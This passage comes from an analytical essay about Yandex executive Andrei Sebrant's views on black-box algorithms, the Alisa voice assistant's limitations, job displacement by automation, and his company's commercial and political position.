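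He blamed some of this caution on journalists, who he thought treated every machine's mistake as a world event. A few weeks earlier he had discussed the subject with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics. Sebrant said Kahneman thought the people most opposed to letting machines make important decisions were treating machines as gods, because they expected perfect answers to problems people had failed to solve for decades. This is a good point about double standards, since machines should be compared with the humans who would otherwise decide. But it still makes sense to watch machines more closely, because a flaw in a widely used program can harm patients in every hospital that runs it, not just those of one careless doctor.

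### Three hundred dimensions

The interviewer then asked about "black boxes", systems whose makers often can't explain their results. Sebrant gave the example of Korolev, a version of Yandex's search algorithm launched in 2017, which turned every query into a vector of 300 numbers representing its meaning.

A smaller version shows how this works. Give each query just two numbers, one for how much it concerns travel and one for how much it concerns food. "Flights to Sochi" might be (0.9, 0.1), "plane tickets to the Black Sea" (0.8, 0.3) and "borscht recipe" (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of how close two queries a and b are is

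similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first two queries score 0.97 and the first and third score 0.22. The program can therefore match the two travel queries even though they share hardly any words.

With 300 numbers the arithmetic is the same, but the program determines what each number represents. Sebrant said that none of the axes had a name in human language and that nobody can picture even five dimensions. He thought a single result could be explained, but that this might take a year's work. He had asked his audience whether they understood the wave function of the electron, and few did, though they used smartphones that depend on it.

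As a former physicist, he would have known the weak point of that comparison. Engineers understand the physics in a phone and can predict what a new chip will do, while the makers of a neural network often can't predict its next mistake. Patients who distrust an unexplained diagnosis mostly want somebody to be able to check it, which doesn't require them to picture 300 dimensions. He was also too pessimistic about names. In 2013, researchers at Google found that some directions in such spaces match familiar ideas, such as the difference between male and female, though these directions need not follow a single axis. Researchers have since found many more in large language models.

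### Alisa

Sebrant spoke openly about the weaknesses of Alisa, the voice assistant that Yandex had launched in October 2017. He said it had one mode for chatting, in which it mostly joked around, and another for searching, in which it was competent but dull to talk to. It also could not refer back ten remarks in a conversation. If a woman asked Alisa to find her husband and then talked about fishing, her next question about the husband would get an arbitrary answer. Sebrant attributed this to a lack of computing power.

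When people complained that Alisa was insolent, Sebrant replied that it had learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations between internet users, and he called it the collective unconscious of the Russian internet. This explanation does not excuse the rudeness, since Yandex chose which conversations to use.

Other users asked why Alisa talked to everybody the same way. Sebrant said that building 50 million separate Alisas was too complex and expensive, and he saw no way to do it within two years. He expected a good Alisa for everyone within a year or two. His caution about personal versions was reasonable at the time, but developers later found a cheaper way to personalize responses. All users share one large model, and the program adds notes about the user to each request. Today's models can also keep track of conversations far longer than ten remarks.

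According to CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026), Yandex brought its teams together that July in a single structure built around Alisa AI and headed by Dmitry Timko. Sebrant had partly anticipated this in the abstract of his Belgrade lecture, where he wrote that the competition between language models was captivating but that less visible changes mattered too, as companies built AI into search, image editing and operating systems. He added that AI was also entering many kinds of robot, and he considered a general-purpose robot as exciting a goal as artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual work a person can.

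### Peasants, operators and nannies

Sebrant was optimistic about jobs and thought people should expect to change occupation. In 2017 he said that machines would replace people in work that needed no creativity and cooperate with them in creative work. He pointed to *404*, an album with lyrics by a neural network that two Yandex analysts, Ivan Yamshchikov and Alexei Tikhonov, had built, and to a melody that another Yandex network generated in the style of the composer Alexander Scriabin. He called these "direct proof" that machines were equal partners in intellectual work. They showed much less than that, because people chose which songwriter and composer to imitate and decided that the results were worth releasing.

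A few months later, in the interview after his machine learning lecture, he said that Yandex and others were already replacing call centre operators with robots, and that nobody dreams of that job as a child. He suggested the operators might retrain as drone operators in a couple of months. He didn't say how many drone operators the world would need, or what they would earn. Drones increasingly fly themselves, so that job may soon be automated too.

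In the podcast interview, Sebrant compared the change to the decline of farming, which once employed 80 per cent of the population and now employs less than 10 per cent in developed countries. He said there had been no moral catastrophe. Some people took to drink when machines replaced horses, but he was sure those who moved to the cities lived richer and more interesting lives. He may well be right on average, but displaced shopkeepers don't live long enough to see the long-term gains. Sebrant half admitted this when he said that the shopkeepers' children would look back on small shops as people now look back on ploughing at dawn.

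He thought jobs were relatively safe if they depended on emotional intelligence, like those of psychologists and nannies, or if they were too new for machines to have learned them from people. The case for psychologists has since weakened, because many people now discuss their troubles with chatbots, and Yandex itself showed AI companions called "lumens" at the 2026 event that Moskal covered.

He also advised people to learn how to teach algorithms, and this advice has held up. Cherkesova reported in *Яндекс привлечёт до 1000 специалистов по обучению ИИ* that Yandex planned to take on up to 1,000 specialists by the end of 2026 to train its AI in finance, medicine and engineering. By his own reasoning, though, these specialists make their original professions less secure as they teach the AI better.

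### Explaining technology from inside a company

Sebrant had a commercial interest in much of what he explained. When he criticised managers who would not trust algorithms, Yandex had been selling machine learning to industry through Yandex Data Factory, whose customers included the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Most of his examples came from Yandex. They may still be sound, and he volunteered Alisa's faults when he could have advertised it, but his position probably inclined him to attribute obstacles to other people's prejudices.

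Sebrant told ITMO News that the media used to decide who could speak to the public, but lost that control once Donald Trump could use Twitter. But technology companies also controlled what people could say and see. Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, and Yandex's front page showed millions of Russians a handful of news headlines chosen by its algorithm. From 2017, a Russian law made large news aggregators responsible for stories from outlets without a state media licence, and Yandex dropped those outlets from its news service.

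He was also impatient with critics of technology. At Western conferences he had heard intellectuals call for a halt to the growth of Facebook and Google to protect liberal democracy. Their tone reminded him of the Soviet institute where he was told that communism was the summit of human development. He doubted that human development had a summit. That is a fair answer to somebody who wants society to stand still, but many critics wanted only particular limits, such as rules on personal data. The interviewer, a historian, pointed out that supervisors had survived every previous technological revolution and asked why minor managers should disappear in this one. Sebrant replied that society always changes, without addressing the point about managers.

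Sebrant criticised startups more bluntly than any other part of his industry. He said that most had become financial instruments, created to return money to investors rather than to solve a problem for users. When the interviewer asked whether there was still a place for romance, he answered that there was no longer a place for sense. He saw hope in new arrangements that let founders keep control of a company after it goes public, and cited Yandex as an example. When Yandex listed its shares in New York in 2011, its founders and other early holders kept shares with ten votes each. Volozh still lost control of the company when he resigned in 2022, after the European Union imposed sanctions on him.
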